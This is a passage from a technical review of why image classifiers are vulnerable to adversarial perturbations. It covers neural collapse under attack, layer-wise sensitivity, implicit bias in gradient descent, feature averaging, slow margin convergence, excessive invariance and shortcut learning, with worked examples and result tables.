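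These assumptions are strong. With ten classes, as in CIFAR-10, the latent vector could have at most nine dimensions, and photographs surely vary in more ways than that. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that real latent variables may not lie on a sphere. The pose of an object, for example, has a different topology.

In simulations, recovery was nearly perfect under favourable conditions and worsened when the latent vectors had more dimensions or the clusters were tighter. The table shows how much of the variance in the latent variables was explained by a linear function of the hidden features.

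| Latent dimensions | Classes | Tightness κ | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 10 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 97.2% |
| 20 | 100 | 10 | 82.1% |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 97.5% |
| 5 | 100 | 50 | 65.5% |

When networks were trained to classify rendered objects, linear models could also use their features to predict properties that were not in the labels. In one collection, the predicted and true sizes of objects had a correlation of 0.99 when the predictions used the features of a ResNet-18, compared with 0.21 when they used raw pixels. In photographs of a real robotic arm, the correlation for vertical position was 0.71 from features and 0.44 from pixels. On ImageNet photographs, linear classifiers did better than chance at detecting most of the factors that human annotators had marked. However, some factors, such as whether a picture was unusually dark, were also detectable in untrained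 networks.

Complete neural collapse and complete recovery can't both hold for the same images. If every picture of a dog has the same features, those features no longer contain the dog's position. But collapse happens when a network fits a finite training set perfectly, whereas the recovery theorem concerns an unlimited supply of images from classes that overlap, so that the true class probabilities are never 0 or 1. The features of test images don't collapse, which leaves room for the partial recovery that Reizinger and colleagues measured.

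Recovery doesn't imply robustness, because the theorem determines h(x) for every image that g can produce but for no others. The proof uses Tietze's extension theorem to extend a continuous function from the set of possible images to all arrays of pixel values, and it places no condition on how steep the extension is. An adversarial perturbation usually moves an image off the set of natural images, where the theorem doesn't determine h(x).

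In the two-input example, let the latent variable z be +1 or −1 and let g(z) = (z, 0.01 × z). Both networks then recover z perfectly, but only one is robust. The theorem also allows g to place two images with very different latent vectors arbitrarily close together, so even perturbations that stay within the set of possible images could be dangerous.

### What a small attack does to the simplex

Su and colleagues tested whether neural collapse survives an adversarial attack. They trained a VGG network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs, long enough for the features to collapse. They then attacked the training images with ten steps of PGD and an L-infinity limit of 8/255. Accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. The features of attacked images from the same class no longer gathered at a point, and the class means no longer formed a simplex. Random noise with a standard deviation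 of 8/255 left the collapse almost unchanged.

When Su and colleagues grouped the attacked features by the class the network now predicted, the mean of each group pointed almost exactly towards that class's vertex. On CIFAR-10 the deviation was about 0.2 radians (11.4°), compared with 96.4° between vertices. They call this "cluster leaping". The attack only raised the loss on the correct class, so the features could have landed between several wrong classes instead of near one.

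In another test, they aimed each attack at the next class in the list, and all the attacks succeeded. The class means of the attacked images again pointed towards the vertices of the target classes, at nearly equal angles, but their lengths were unequal and the individual images were more spread out around them. They found the same behaviour on CIFAR-100 and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

So a wide feature-space margin did not protect these networks. The vertices were as far apart as they could be, yet a perturbation of 8/255 could move an image's features from one vertex to another. The feature map must be extremely steep in some directions around the training images, even though it is nearly flat in random ones.

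Adversarially trained networks behaved differently. Su and colleagues trained them until they classified both the clean and the attacked training images perfectly, and the features of both sets collapsed to simplices. The two simplices coincided as the angle between corresponding class means shrank towards zero, although the features of attacked images remained more spread out. The category labels were the same as before, so they are compatible with a simplex that withstands attack, at least on the training set. Attacked test images formed no simplex, and robust accuracy was below 40%.

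A network can also be robust without its features forming a simplex. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that applies the cross-entropy loss to clean images and penalizes changes in the network's probabilities under attack. Su and colleagues found no neural collapse in networks trained this way, even though the networks fitted the training data and resisted attacks. Their measures of the features' distance from collapse were about ten times as high as with ordinary adversarial training. *CÆNL* (2026), which uses collapse to guide the choice of training examples, accordingly treats robustness as a separate empirical question from the compactness of clean features.

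### Where in the network does the sensitivity arise?

The penultimate layer is where the damage shows, but it may begin earlier. Three sets of experiments seem to disagree about this.

Su and colleagues computed the mean features of each class on clean training images at each of the earlier layers of their standard networks, then assigned attacked images to the class with the nearest mean. In the early layers this classifier was right about 40% of the time on attacked images, while the full network was always wrong. By their measures of collapse, attacked images in the early layers looked much like clean ones. This suggests that the early layers are fairly stable and that the errors arise mainly in the later ones.

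Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, came to the opposite conclusion, that retraining the early layers is both necessary and sufficient for robustness. They divided VGG and ResNet networks into six blocks, then reset and retrained some blocks while keeping the rest frozen. On CIFAR-10, adversarially retraining the early blocks of a standard network made it robust, but retraining only the late blocks did not. Retraining only the first two blocks of an adversarially trained network on clean images removed its robustness but hardly changed its clean accuracy.

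That conclusion is too strong for larger images. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the middle blocks also mattered a great deal. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest that this is partly because the early blocks contain few of the network's weights. Even in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, no single layer was decisive, and the gains accumulated over roughly the first seven layers.

In a small, preliminary experiment with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, attacks again seemed to take effect in the later layers. The experiment used linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept from one layer's features, trained on pictures of fruit and vegetables. When an attack turned a lemon into a tomato, the probe for "sphere" switched on in the last layer but didn't change in the first layer or a middle one. The probe for "yellow" stayed on throughout an attack that turned a lemon into a banana.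 The experiment illustrates these results with a handful of images. The shape probes were also less accurate in the early layers, so they could have missed a change there.

All three observations can be true because they measure different things. Suppose an attack shifts an image's features by 1% of the distance between class centres after the first block, and each later block quadruples this relative shift. The shift is 4% after the second block, 16% after the third and 64% after the fourth. If it points directly towards another class centre, a nearest-centre classifier stays correct until the shift passes 50%, which happens at the fourth block. A probe for a concept would also respond late. A sensitive comparison of clean and attacked features could detect the shift after the first block.

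Siddiqui and Breuel plotted the features of clean and attacked images in two dimensions. The two sets differed clearly after the first block, and the difference grew with depth until they hardly overlapped after the fourth. This can be consistent with cluster leaping, in which attacked features end up near another class's vertex, because Su and colleagues measured the direction of class averages, whereas Siddiqui and Breuel plotted features from individual positions in the image. Attacked features can point towards a vertex on average and still differ from clean ones in length and spread, as Su and colleagues also observed.

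Growth from block to block doesn't explain why retraining the late blocks fails, because in the simple calculation reducing growth in any block would help equally. The attacks probably explain the difference. Su and colleagues designed theirs to fool the full network, then tested the early-layer classifiers on the same images without attacking those classifiers directly. Siddiqui and Breuel ran new attacks against each retrained network. If an attacker can manipulate most of what the early blocks pass on, later blocks have little reliable information to use, however they are trained. The 40% figure therefore shows only that class information in the early layers survives one particular attack, which isn't enough to show that those layers are robust.

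Siddiqui and Breuel's experiments are the better guide to where robustness has to come from, at least on small images. They also reset individual layers of a standard ResNet-50 to their untrained state. Resetting early layers tended to make the network considerably more robust, though it usually lowered clean accuracy, and resetting a layer never made the network much more vulnerable. They take this as a sign that the vulnerability comes from training and not merely from the architecture.

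## Why would gradient descent choose brittle features when robust ones exist?

In several simple settings, researchers have proved that gradient descent finds a brittle network even though a robust one fits the training data equally well. Most of these proofs rely on the fact that gradient descent on cross-entropy tends towards networks that separate the classes with small weights, and the network with the smallest weights isn't always the one whose decision boundary is farthest from the data.

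### Weight on a feature that never varies

Nar and colleagues analyse the simplest case, a linear classifier with a bias (constant) term. If each class has one example, at (11, 1) and (9, 1), the examples differ only in their first feature, so the best boundary is the line where that feature equals 10, and the margin is 1.

Gradient descent finds a different line. It treats the bias b as one more weight, attached to an input that is always 1. It then tends towards the solution that minimises w1² + w2² + b² while giving the two examples scores of +1 and −1:

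11 × w1 + w2 + b = 1

9 × w1 + w2 + b = −1

These equations give w1 = 1 and w2 + b = −10. The best boundary puts the whole −10 into b, which makes the sum of squares 101. Splitting it equally, with w2 = −5 and b = −5, lowers the sum to 51. The margin is then 1 divided by the length of w = (1, −5), or 1/√26 ≈ 0.20. Raising the second feature of (11, 1) from 1 to 1.2 brings the point's score to zero, even though that feature is the same in both classes.

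The general theorem covers separable data in an affine subspace, which is a flat surface that need not pass through the origin. Suppose the features are constant in several perpendicular directions, with the values Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on. The margin after training is then at most

1 / √(1/γ² + B² × (Δ₁² + Δ₂² + …))

where γ is the best possible margin and B is the bias, after scaling the weights so that the closest scores from opposite classes differ by 2. In the example γ is 1, B is −5 and the only constant direction has the value 1, so the bound is again 1/√26. Every further constant direction with a non-zero value lowers the bound. Moving the two examples to (1, 0) and (−1, 0) removes the problem, because the constant value is then zero.

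Hidden features seem to occupy few dimensions. Nar and colleagues trained a four-layer network to tell planes from horses in CIFAR-10. When they used gradient descent with momentum, the network's 84 hidden features varied in only two dimensions. When they used Adam or batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network during training, almost all the variation lay in 20 dimensions.

However, the theorem treats the features as fixed, and the mechanism it describes doesn't operate under neural collapse. In a collapsed network, the readout weights point along the class means, measured from their common centre, so they put no weight on directions in which the features are constant. Su and colleagues still attacked such networks with complete success, so misplaced readout weight can't be the main cause of these networks' vulnerability.

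As a remedy, Nar and colleagues propose differential training, which computes the loss on differences between examples from opposite classes. In the example, the only difference is (2, 0), so the second weight gets no gradient and the classifier finds the widest margin. They prove this works for linear classifiers in general. In deep networks, the method did not widen the input-space margin until they switched to a squared error, which drives the two scores in each pair to differ by 1.

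They tested this squared-error version on planes and horses. It classified 94.65% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 93.65% for cross-entropy. PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which are both gradient-based, needed much larger perturbations to fool it. The section reporting this is headed "Differential Training Removes Adversarial Examples", which is too strong because gradient masking could have defeated both attacks. A test by current standards would add an attack designed for this loss, an attack that doesn't use gradients, and AutoAttack.

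Even if the gain is real, it doesn't show that cross-entropy in particular causes poor margins, which Nar and colleagues concede can also arise with other losses. Pairing the examples under a logistic loss failed, so most of the gain probably came from the squared error, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### Many small pushes

A preference for small weights also reduces robustness in networks with a hidden layer. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, illustrate this with a data set that has as many examples as inputs. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, that is 3,072 examples. Each example has the value √3072, about 55.4, in its own position and zero everywhere else. Half of the examples are labelled positive and half negative.

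Two networks with one hidden neuron per example can both output exactly +1 or −1 on every example. In the first, a neuron responds only when its own input exceeds half the usual value. In the second, the neurons have no threshold and respond to any positive input.

A perturbation must have a length of at least 27.7 to succeed against the network with thresholds, but a length of 2.83 is enough to turn the other network's output from +1 into −1. To do this, the attacker raises each of the 1,536 inputs that belong to negative examples by 0.072. Each corresponding neuron responds with only 0.0013, but together they subtract 2 from the output. The effect builds up across neurons just as it does across pixels in the linear explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues.

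Thresholds block these small pushes, but they require the robust network to have a bias of −1 in every neuron and first-layer weights twice as large as the brittle network's. Training favours a large score relative to the size of the weights, so it favours the brittle network.

Vardi and colleagues study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in two-layer ReLU networks. They prove that if the training examples are few and nearly perpendicular to each other, every solution that gradient flow can approach as the loss goes to zero is brittle, whatever the network's width and starting weights. A single perturbation, with its sign reversed for one of the classes, changes the classification of every training example. This perturbation depends only on the data, so it works on any such network trained on the same data. This fits the finding of Szegedy and colleagues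 that adversarial examples made for one network are often misclassified by another.

For randomly placed examples with 3,072 inputs, the theorem covers only training sets of fewer than about ten examples, but the effect seems to extend to much larger ones. In experiments with up to 1,000 inputs and about 31,600 examples, a single perturbation far smaller than the examples changed the network's classification of every example near the margin, which was at least 92% of the data. Networks with 100 and with 8,000 hidden neurons were about equally brittle. However, the examples were random points with random labels, so a network could only memorise them. The experiments therefore tested attacks on training data and don't show what happens when a network has learned something that generalises.

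### Feature averaging

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) closes that gap by replacing the isolated points with clusters. A network trained on clustered data classifies new examples correctly but is still brittle. The proof holds for any starting weights, but it doesn't identify what the network has learned. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) conjectured that the neurons learn the average of the clusters in each class, and Li and colleagues proved a version of this.

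Li and colleagues study data with k clusters, whose centres are perpendicular and have length √d, where d is the input dimension. Each centre represents a separate cue, and an example is one centre plus random noise. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes, and the label gives only the class, not the cluster. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, half of which add to the score for the positive class and half of which subtract from it. Training adjusts only the neurons' incoming weights, which start at very small random values.

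After enough steps of gradient descent, all the neurons on the positive side have nearly the same weights, a multiple of the sum of the positive centres. The same holds for the neurons on the negative side and the negative centres. The network classifies unaltered data almost perfectly, but L2 perturbations of order √(d/k) reduce its accuracy to almost zero. A network with one thresholded neuron per cluster would withstand perturbations of order √d.

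In an example with ten clusters, five in each class, and d = 3,072, an input starts at the centre of a positive cluster. The averaged classifier compares the input's total match with the positive centres to its total match with the negative centres. These totals start at 3,072 and 0. Subtracting a tenth of every positive centre and adding a tenth of every negative centre lowers the positive total by 1,536 and raises the negative total by 1,536. The totals are then tied, and pushing further in the same direction changes the answer. The perturbation that produces the tie has a length of √(3072/10), or about 17.5. Half the distance between two centres is 39.2, and no classifier can put its boundary farther than that from both.

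The attacked example still contains nine-tenths of its own cue and only a tenth of each opposing cue. A network that detected each cue separately would still classify it correctly, but the averaged classifier's output depends only on the totals.

Averaging the centres takes smaller weights than detecting each one separately. Suppose the centres are rescaled to length 1 and the network must give a score of 1 at each of the five positive centres. With a separate neuron for each centre, the squared weights of the two layers add up to at least 10. A single neuron that points along the sum of the five centres gives the same scores with a total of about 4.5.

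Min and Vidal explain how gradient descent arrives at brittle features. When the starting weights are tiny, each neuron's weights first change direction and only later grow in size. Each neuron on the positive side turns towards the sum of the positive examples that activate it, and away from any negative ones. Suppose its direction has a cosine of 0.6 with one positive centre and 0.4 with each of the other four. All five have the same influence on a ReLU neuron, so it turns towards their average and is no longer aligned most closely with the first.

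They then keep the labels but change the activation function, raising the neuron's response to a power p and dividing by the length of its weights raised to p − 1. This multiplies each example's influence by the cosine raised to the power p − 1. With p = 3, the nearest centre has 0.36/0.16 = 2.25 times the influence of each other centre. That is more than the 1.5 to 1 ratio in the neuron's present direction, so the neuron turns towards the nearest centre. With p = 2, the two ratios are equal and the neuron stays where it is. Separate neurons also now need smaller squared weights than a single neuron that covers all five centres, which reverses the earlier result. At p = 3, the single neuron needs about 22, while separate neurons still need 10.

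In simulations with ten clusters and 1,000 inputs, ReLU neurons learned the two class averages, while neurons with p = 3 learned all ten centres. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) reports that Min and Vidal proved in 2025 that gradient flow reaches robust solutions with this activation on clustered data. So category labels cause feature averaging only in combination with the ReLU and gradient descent.

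The activation also helped outside the theory's assumptions, though perhaps for another reason. Min and Vidal trained shallow networks to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, so each digit was a hidden cluster. Higher powers gave higher robust accuracy under a strong version of PGD, but the neurons did not learn the individual digits. Min and Vidal suspect that robustness improved because the hidden features varied in more dimensions than with the ReLU. Gradient masking is another possibility, because high powers make a neuron's response nearly flat for inputs that don't match its weights.

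### Labels that name each cue

Li and colleagues also prove a converse for a network trained to name the cluster instead of the class, with one output for each cluster. To get a two-class answer, they sum the probabilities of the positive clusters and subtract those of the negative ones. Gradient descent aligns each neuron with a single cluster centre, and the network withstands perturbations of order √d, the best possible order.

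Detailed labels alone don't guarantee robustness, because a brittle network can also fit them. Li and colleagues construct one in which the output for each cluster responds to that cluster's centre plus the sum of all the centres in its class. At any centre, the correct output is twice as large as the outputs for the other clusters of the same class, and the outputs for the opposite class are zero. This network classifies every cluster correctly with almost no loss, but perturbations of the order of √(d/k) can make it misclassify. Gradient descent happens to find a robust network instead, so robustness depends on the optimiser as well as the labels.

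The table gives the distance from a cluster centre to the two-class boundary for idealised versions of these networks, with 3,072 inputs and the clusters divided equally between the classes.

| What the network computes | 10 clusters | 1,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Average cue of each class | 17.5 | 1.8 |
| Separate cues, outputs added up within each class | 22.6 | 2.5 |
| Each cue plus the sum for its class, highest output decides | 27.7 | 3.5 |
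| Separate cues, highest output decides | 39.2 | 39.2 |

Learning separate cues is not enough. If the network adds up the outputs for each class, many small pushes accumulate, as in the network without thresholds in the example by Vardi and colleagues. Adding up probabilities instead avoids this weakness because the softmax exaggerates differences between outputs, so the highest one dominates.

The proofs apply to far more extreme cases than ten clusters and 3,072 inputs. They require the number of inputs to grow at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of clusters, which suggests roughly ten billion inputs for ten clusters. They also guarantee robustness for the cluster-labelled network only up to √d/10, or 5.5 with 3,072 inputs. The averaged network fails at 17.5, so the guarantee proves no advantage in this case. It proves one only with more than about 100 clusters.

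### Two labels against ten

Experiments suggest that the averaging itself doesn't need such extreme conditions. Li and colleagues simulated ten clusters with 3,072 inputs. With two labels, each neuron matched all five centres of its class about equally well, but with ten labels, each matched only one. The averaging still occurred with 50,000 training examples instead of 1,000, and with centres of unequal length. But it did require a small learning rate and small starting weights, which practitioners don't always use.

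They repeated the comparison with photographs by merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They replaced the final layer of a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10 with a small two-layer network and trained only that part. The weights showed the same contrast between averaged and separate cues, and the result was similar with image features from CLIP. In both cases an earlier network had computed the features that made up the clusters, so these tests show averaging in the last layers and don't measure how far a picture is from the boundary.

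To test robustness, they trained complete ResNet-18 networks from scratch with either two or ten labels. The two-class task was odd against even digits for handwritten digits, and again five classes against five for CIFAR-10. As the perturbations grew, the networks trained with ten labels had higher robust accuracy on the two-class task than those trained with two, whether the perturbations were measured in L2 or L-infinity distance. The same was true on the simulated clusters in L2.

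These comparisons support the claim that detailed labels help, but they are a poor test of the theorem. Li and colleagues converted the ten outputs into a two-class answer by summing logits rather than probabilities. In the idealised setting with ten clusters, summing logits gives a distance of 22.6 instead of 39.2, which removes most of the predicted benefit, so something else may have helped the ResNets. Li and colleagues also used only standard PGD attacks, so gradient masking could have made the networks appear more robust than they were.

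Adversarial training on the simulated clusters with only two labels also made the neurons separate the cues to some extent, though less cleanly than training with ten labels did. The network was almost as robust as the one trained with ten labels. So in this setting, changing the training inputs can make up for much of the detail missing from the labels.

### Are these attacks small enough?

Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) object in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* that the attacks in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* are about as strong as the signal itself, and that people would notice them. The objection also applies to some extent to the worked example, where a perturbation of 17.5 is almost a third of the length of a cluster centre (55.4).

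Real attacks are much smaller. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a length of about 1.7. If the typical pixel value is around a half, the picture has a length of about 28, so the perturbation is about 6% as long. A network that averages over k cues fails when the perturbation is 1/√k as long as the signal, so failing at 6% takes about 250 cues. A photograph could plausibly contain that many, since textures, edges and parts all carry some information about the class. But nobody has shown that these cues form perpendicular clusters in the pixels, and ten merged object classes are far too few to explain attacks of this size.

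### Has training stopped too early?

Haldar and colleagues instead propose that gradient descent is heading toward the robust network, but that training stops before it gets there.

Their example is telling birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most birds from most insects, but a hummingbird's wings can be shorter than a large insect's. Having a beak distinguishes the remaining birds from insects. A boundary that uses both features can stay far from every example. But early in training, the boundary depends too heavily on wing length, and it passes close to some examples even though it classifies them correctly.

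The delay comes from the step size. Gradient descent uses one step size for all the weights, and it has to be small enough for the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, which is the direction in which the data vary most. The loss is much flatter in directions with little variation, so the same steps make slow progress there. For linear classifiers and two-layer linear networks, Haldar and colleagues derive that the number of steps grows with the square of the ratio between the data's spread in the high-variance and low-variance directions. If one feature has 100 times the spread of another, the less variable one takes about 10,000 times as many steps. The loss falls quickly to a level set by how much the classes overlap in the high-variance features, and only slowly after that, so training can look finished while the boundary is still moving.

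Weight on the low-variance feature x2 made the model vulnerable in the earlier example, but weight on the low-variance feature helps here because wing length can't separate the classes on its own, as x1 could. The theory also overstates the delay in its own example. It bases training time on a feature's spread within each class, which is zero for a beak that every bird has and every insect lacks, so the predicted time is infinite. But the gradient for that feature isn't zero, so gradient descent would learn it in a finite time.

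The theory predicts that very long standard training should make networks robust, and the experiments appear to confirm this spectacularly. Haldar and colleagues trained convolutional networks for up to 1,000 passes through handwritten digits and 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10, long after the loss had reached almost zero. On the digits they also used a second-order method, which adapts the step size to the curvature in each direction. Robust accuracy kept rising:

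| Data | Perturbation (L-infinity) | Long standard training | Earlier figures they cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, second-order method | 0.3 | about 80% | 3.5% for standard training |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | about 60% | 0% for standard training, 47% for adversarial training |

These figures are hard to believe because standard training would have beaten adversarial training without using any perturbed images, and the only attack tested was PGD. Very long training is also especially prone to gradient masking. As the logits grow, the probability of the correct class approaches 1 and the gradient of the loss shrinks. Once the correct logit leads by about 100, single-precision arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero, and an attack that follows it can't move. Attacking the logits directly would avoid this problem and could show whether the gain is real.

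Other evidence also suggests that long training is not a general cure. When Haldar and colleagues added batch normalisation, which most modern image classifiers use, the gain from long training disappeared. They attribute this to batch-normalised networks favouring a different kind of margin. The collapsed networks that Su and colleagues attacked had also been trained for a long time but were still vulnerable.

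Perhaps the most useful part of this account is its explanation of adversarial training. Perturbing the examples spreads them in every direction, including those in which the original data hardly vary. The loss then curves more in those directions, so gradient descent makes faster progress there, even though the labels are unchanged.

Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that convergence can be extremely slow even in a tiny non-linear network. Their network has one input and two ReLU neurons, and is trained on two examples, at −1 and +1. The best boundary is at 0, with a margin of 1. Gradient descent tends towards this boundary, but the remaining distance shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps.

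The biases usually start at zero, which puts the boundary in the best position if the two neurons start with the right signs. Training first moves the boundary away, because one neuron usually starts with a larger weight and the biases grow by different amounts. Later, the boundary's position equals the difference between the biases divided by the combined size of the weights. That difference settles at a constant while the weights grow only as fast as ln t, so the boundary moves back very slowly. In about a tenth of successful runs, the constant is at least 1, and getting within 0.01 of the best margin takes more than 10⁴⁰ steps.

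Slow convergence need not make a network brittle. In a run where the constant is 1, the boundary is about 0.1 from its best position after 100,000 steps of size 0.05, so the network has about 90% of the largest possible margin. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, which is plausible, but their example gives no reason to expect margins as narrow as those of real image classifiers. A network that averages its cues, moreover, would remain brittle however long it trained.

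## What relevant information can a classifier learn to ignore?

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied cases where the input changes enough that a person sees a different object, but the network's output stays the same. They call this excessive invariance. It is the opposite of the failure that small adversarial perturbations expose, in which a network reacts too strongly to changes that don't matter. They name cross-entropy as a major reason for excessive invariance, because the loss rewards a network for having information about the label in its logits but gives it no reason to use further cues once the logits identify the class.

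One artificial example has an inner and an outer class of points, and each point has 100 coordinates. Inner points lie at distance 1 from the origin, and outer points at distance 10. A classifier that measures this distance from the first 99 coordinates alone classifies every test point correctly. But raising the last coordinate of an inner point to about 10 moves it to the outer class, and the classifier still labels it as inner.

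### Changing the picture but not the logits

An ordinary network discards information on the way to its output, which makes it hard to find out what it has ignored. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built a network that discards nothing. Every layer is invertible, so the output has as many numbers as the picture, and running the network backwards recovers the picture exactly. A fixed set of the output numbers, one per class, serves as the logits. The rest, called nuisance variables, do not affect the decision. For a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, there are 10 logits and 774 nuisance variables. The network is about as accurate as an ordinary one, with an error on ImageNet of 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for a ResNet-18.

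To see what the logits leave out, Jacobsen and colleagues combined the logits from one picture with the nuisance variables from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture has exactly the same 1,000 ImageNet logits as the first picture but looks like the second. They could attach practically any content to any set of logits this way. A standard ResNet-152 can't run backwards, so they used gradient descent on the pixels to find pictures with different content but approximately the same logits.

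Such a picture can show too little sensitivity or too much, depending on which photograph it is compared with. Suppose it looks like a dog but has the same logits as a photograph of a goose. The classifier is too insensitive to the change from the goose photograph, because the content has changed and the output hasn't. Compared with the dog photograph, the output has changed even though the content is the same, which shows too much sensitivity. If the picture is close enough to the dog photograph, it is also an ordinary adversarial example.

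A standard network can confidently assign an image to one class even when the image is nearly identical to a photograph of another. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) started from one photograph and moved step by step towards another, removing from each step the part that would change the network's confidence in the original class. With a standard ResNet-50, the final images differed from the target photographs by only 0.046 on average in L-infinity, or about 12 brightness steps out of 255. The network's confidence in the original class stayed high along the whole straight line from the original photograph to the final image. By contrast, with ordinary targeted attacks, confidence in the target class typically falls to almost zero partway between the attacked image and a real photograph of that class.

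### Two copies of the label

Jacobsen and colleagues explain the failure with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Write z_s for the logits and z_n for the nuisance variables. Because the network is invertible, the two together contain everything the picture x reveals about the label y, and the chain rule divides this information into two parts:

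I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

The first term is the information the logits contain about the label, and the second is the information the nuisance variables add once the logits are known. With ten equally common digits, the label carries log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits of information. If the logits identify every digit, the first term is 3.32 bits and the second is zero. The nuisance variables might still contain all 3.32 bits on their own, but they add nothing because the logits already contain the same information.

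This is roughly what happened on handwritten digits. A separate classifier that saw only the nuisance variables had a test error of 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% for the logits. Both the nuisance variables and the logits contained enough information to predict the label, but the network used only the logits. This does no harm until something disturbs the cue that the logits depend on.

Their remedy, the independence cross-entropy loss, trains a second classifier to predict the label from the nuisance variables, and trains the main network to make it fail:

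min over θ, max over φ of [ −ln p_s + ln p_n ]

θ is the main network's weights and φ is the nuisance classifier's. The logits give the correct class probability p_s, and the nuisance classifier gives it p_n. If both are 0.99, the two terms cancel. If p_s stays at 0.99 but the nuisance classifier can only guess among ten digits, p_n is 0.1 and the total falls to about −2.29. An invertible network can't lower p_n by discarding information, so it has to move whatever predicts the label into the logits. In practice, Jacobsen and colleagues add another term that makes the nuisance variables more like independent random noise.

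They prove that if the nuisance variables contain no information about the label, and still contain none after a change in the data, then the logits keep all the information the picture contains about the label. After Ryota Tomioka spotted a mistake in the proof, they added the assumption that the logits and nuisance variables have no synergy. For example, suppose the label is 1 when two random bits differ and 0 when they match. If one bit is in the logits and the other is in the nuisance variables, neither contains any information about the label alone, but together they determine it.

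Training only partly met the theorem's main condition. With the new loss, the nuisance classifier's error rose to 27.70%, while the error from the logits was almost unchanged at 0.38%. Guessing would give an error of about 90%. By Fano's inequality, a standard bound in information theory, an error of 27.70% on ten equally common classes means that at least 1.6 of the 3.3 bits of label information remained in the nuisance variables. Jacobsen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that they removed most of it. After training with the new loss, exchanging nuisance variables did change a digit's style but no longer its identity.

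### When the easy cue disappears

To test the loss under a change in the data, Jacobsen and colleagues made shiftMNIST, two altered versions of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. In one, each training image has an extra pixel whose position gives away the digit, and the test images lack it. In the other, each digit has its own type of background texture during training, and the test images pair digits and textures at random. All the networks had training errors below 1%. Their errors on the altered test images were much higher:

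| Network and loss | Pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.80% | 87.83% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Invertible network, independence cross-entropy | 34.73% | 59.99% |

The paper credits the new loss with reducing the error by up to 38% (39.07 percentage points according to the table's entries). That figure compares the invertible network with the ResNet, so it includes the effects of changing both the loss and the architecture. With the architecture held fixed, the new loss lowers the error by 22.36 points in the pixel test and 13.72 in the texture test. Switching from the ResNet to the invertible network without changing the loss lowers it by 16.71 and 14.12 points, respectively.

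The loss therefore affects which cues a network uses, but the network still misclassified more than a third of the digits after a single pixel was removed, possibly because a cue can be present in the logits without determining which logit is highest.

These experiments provide little evidence about small perturbations, because they remove a cue entirely or replace the whole background rather than search for the most damaging change within a size limit. Jacobsen and colleagues didn't report robust accuracy for models trained with the new loss.

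The loss also doesn't distinguish robust features from brittle ones in the earlier two-number example, where x1 is 1 or −1 and x2 is a hundredth of x1. Let the nuisance variable be x1 − 100 × x2, which is zero for every example and so contains no information about the class. The network's score can then be either x1 or 100 × x2. Both versions are invertible and have the same independence loss, even with the additional term, but the version that uses x2 can be attacked with a perturbation a hundredth the size.

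### Shortcuts

The extra pixel in shiftMNIST is an artificial shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Real data contain shortcuts too. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, very few men are blond, so a network trained to detect blond hair can get most pictures right partly by detecting gender.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested whether a more demanding objective prevents this. A generative classifier learns what inputs of each class look like, then chooses the class under which a new input is most probable. It has to model the whole input, so learning one good cue isn't enough. The study compared generative classifiers with cross-entropy networks on five datasets, measuring accuracy on either the worst-performing group of examples or data from a new source. The generative classifiers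 did better on all five, by 8 to 47 percentage points over ordinary cross-entropy training. On CelebA, accuracy for the worst group rose from 50.5% to 69.4%, although balancing the classes in a cross-entropy network's training data raised it to 68.9%.

Their measurements also support the explanation that once a network can use a shortcut to classify an example correctly and confidently, that example provides almost no gradient for learning other cues. On a collection of online comments, the cross-entropy network's gradient quickly vanished for the examples on which the shortcut worked, while the generative classifier's gradient stayed about the same size throughout training.

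In the image comparisons, the generative models had different architectures from the classifiers and were much larger, but on the comments Li, Kumar and Pathak could train the same architecture both ways. Accuracy on the worst group was 35.7% with cross-entropy and 61.4% with the generative objective, while average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 79.8%. When they kept the cross-entropy objective and added the task of predicting the text without knowing its class, worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, so training the network to represent more of the input didn't help when the class decision could still rely on the shortcut.

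Generative classifiers aren't always better than those trained with cross-entropy. In simulations with a reliable cue, a shortcut and many noisy features, a simple generative method ignored the shortcut almost entirely. But when the reliable cue was four times as variable, the generative method did worse than the cross-entropy one, even on examples where the shortcut was misleading.

### Robust to changes that matter

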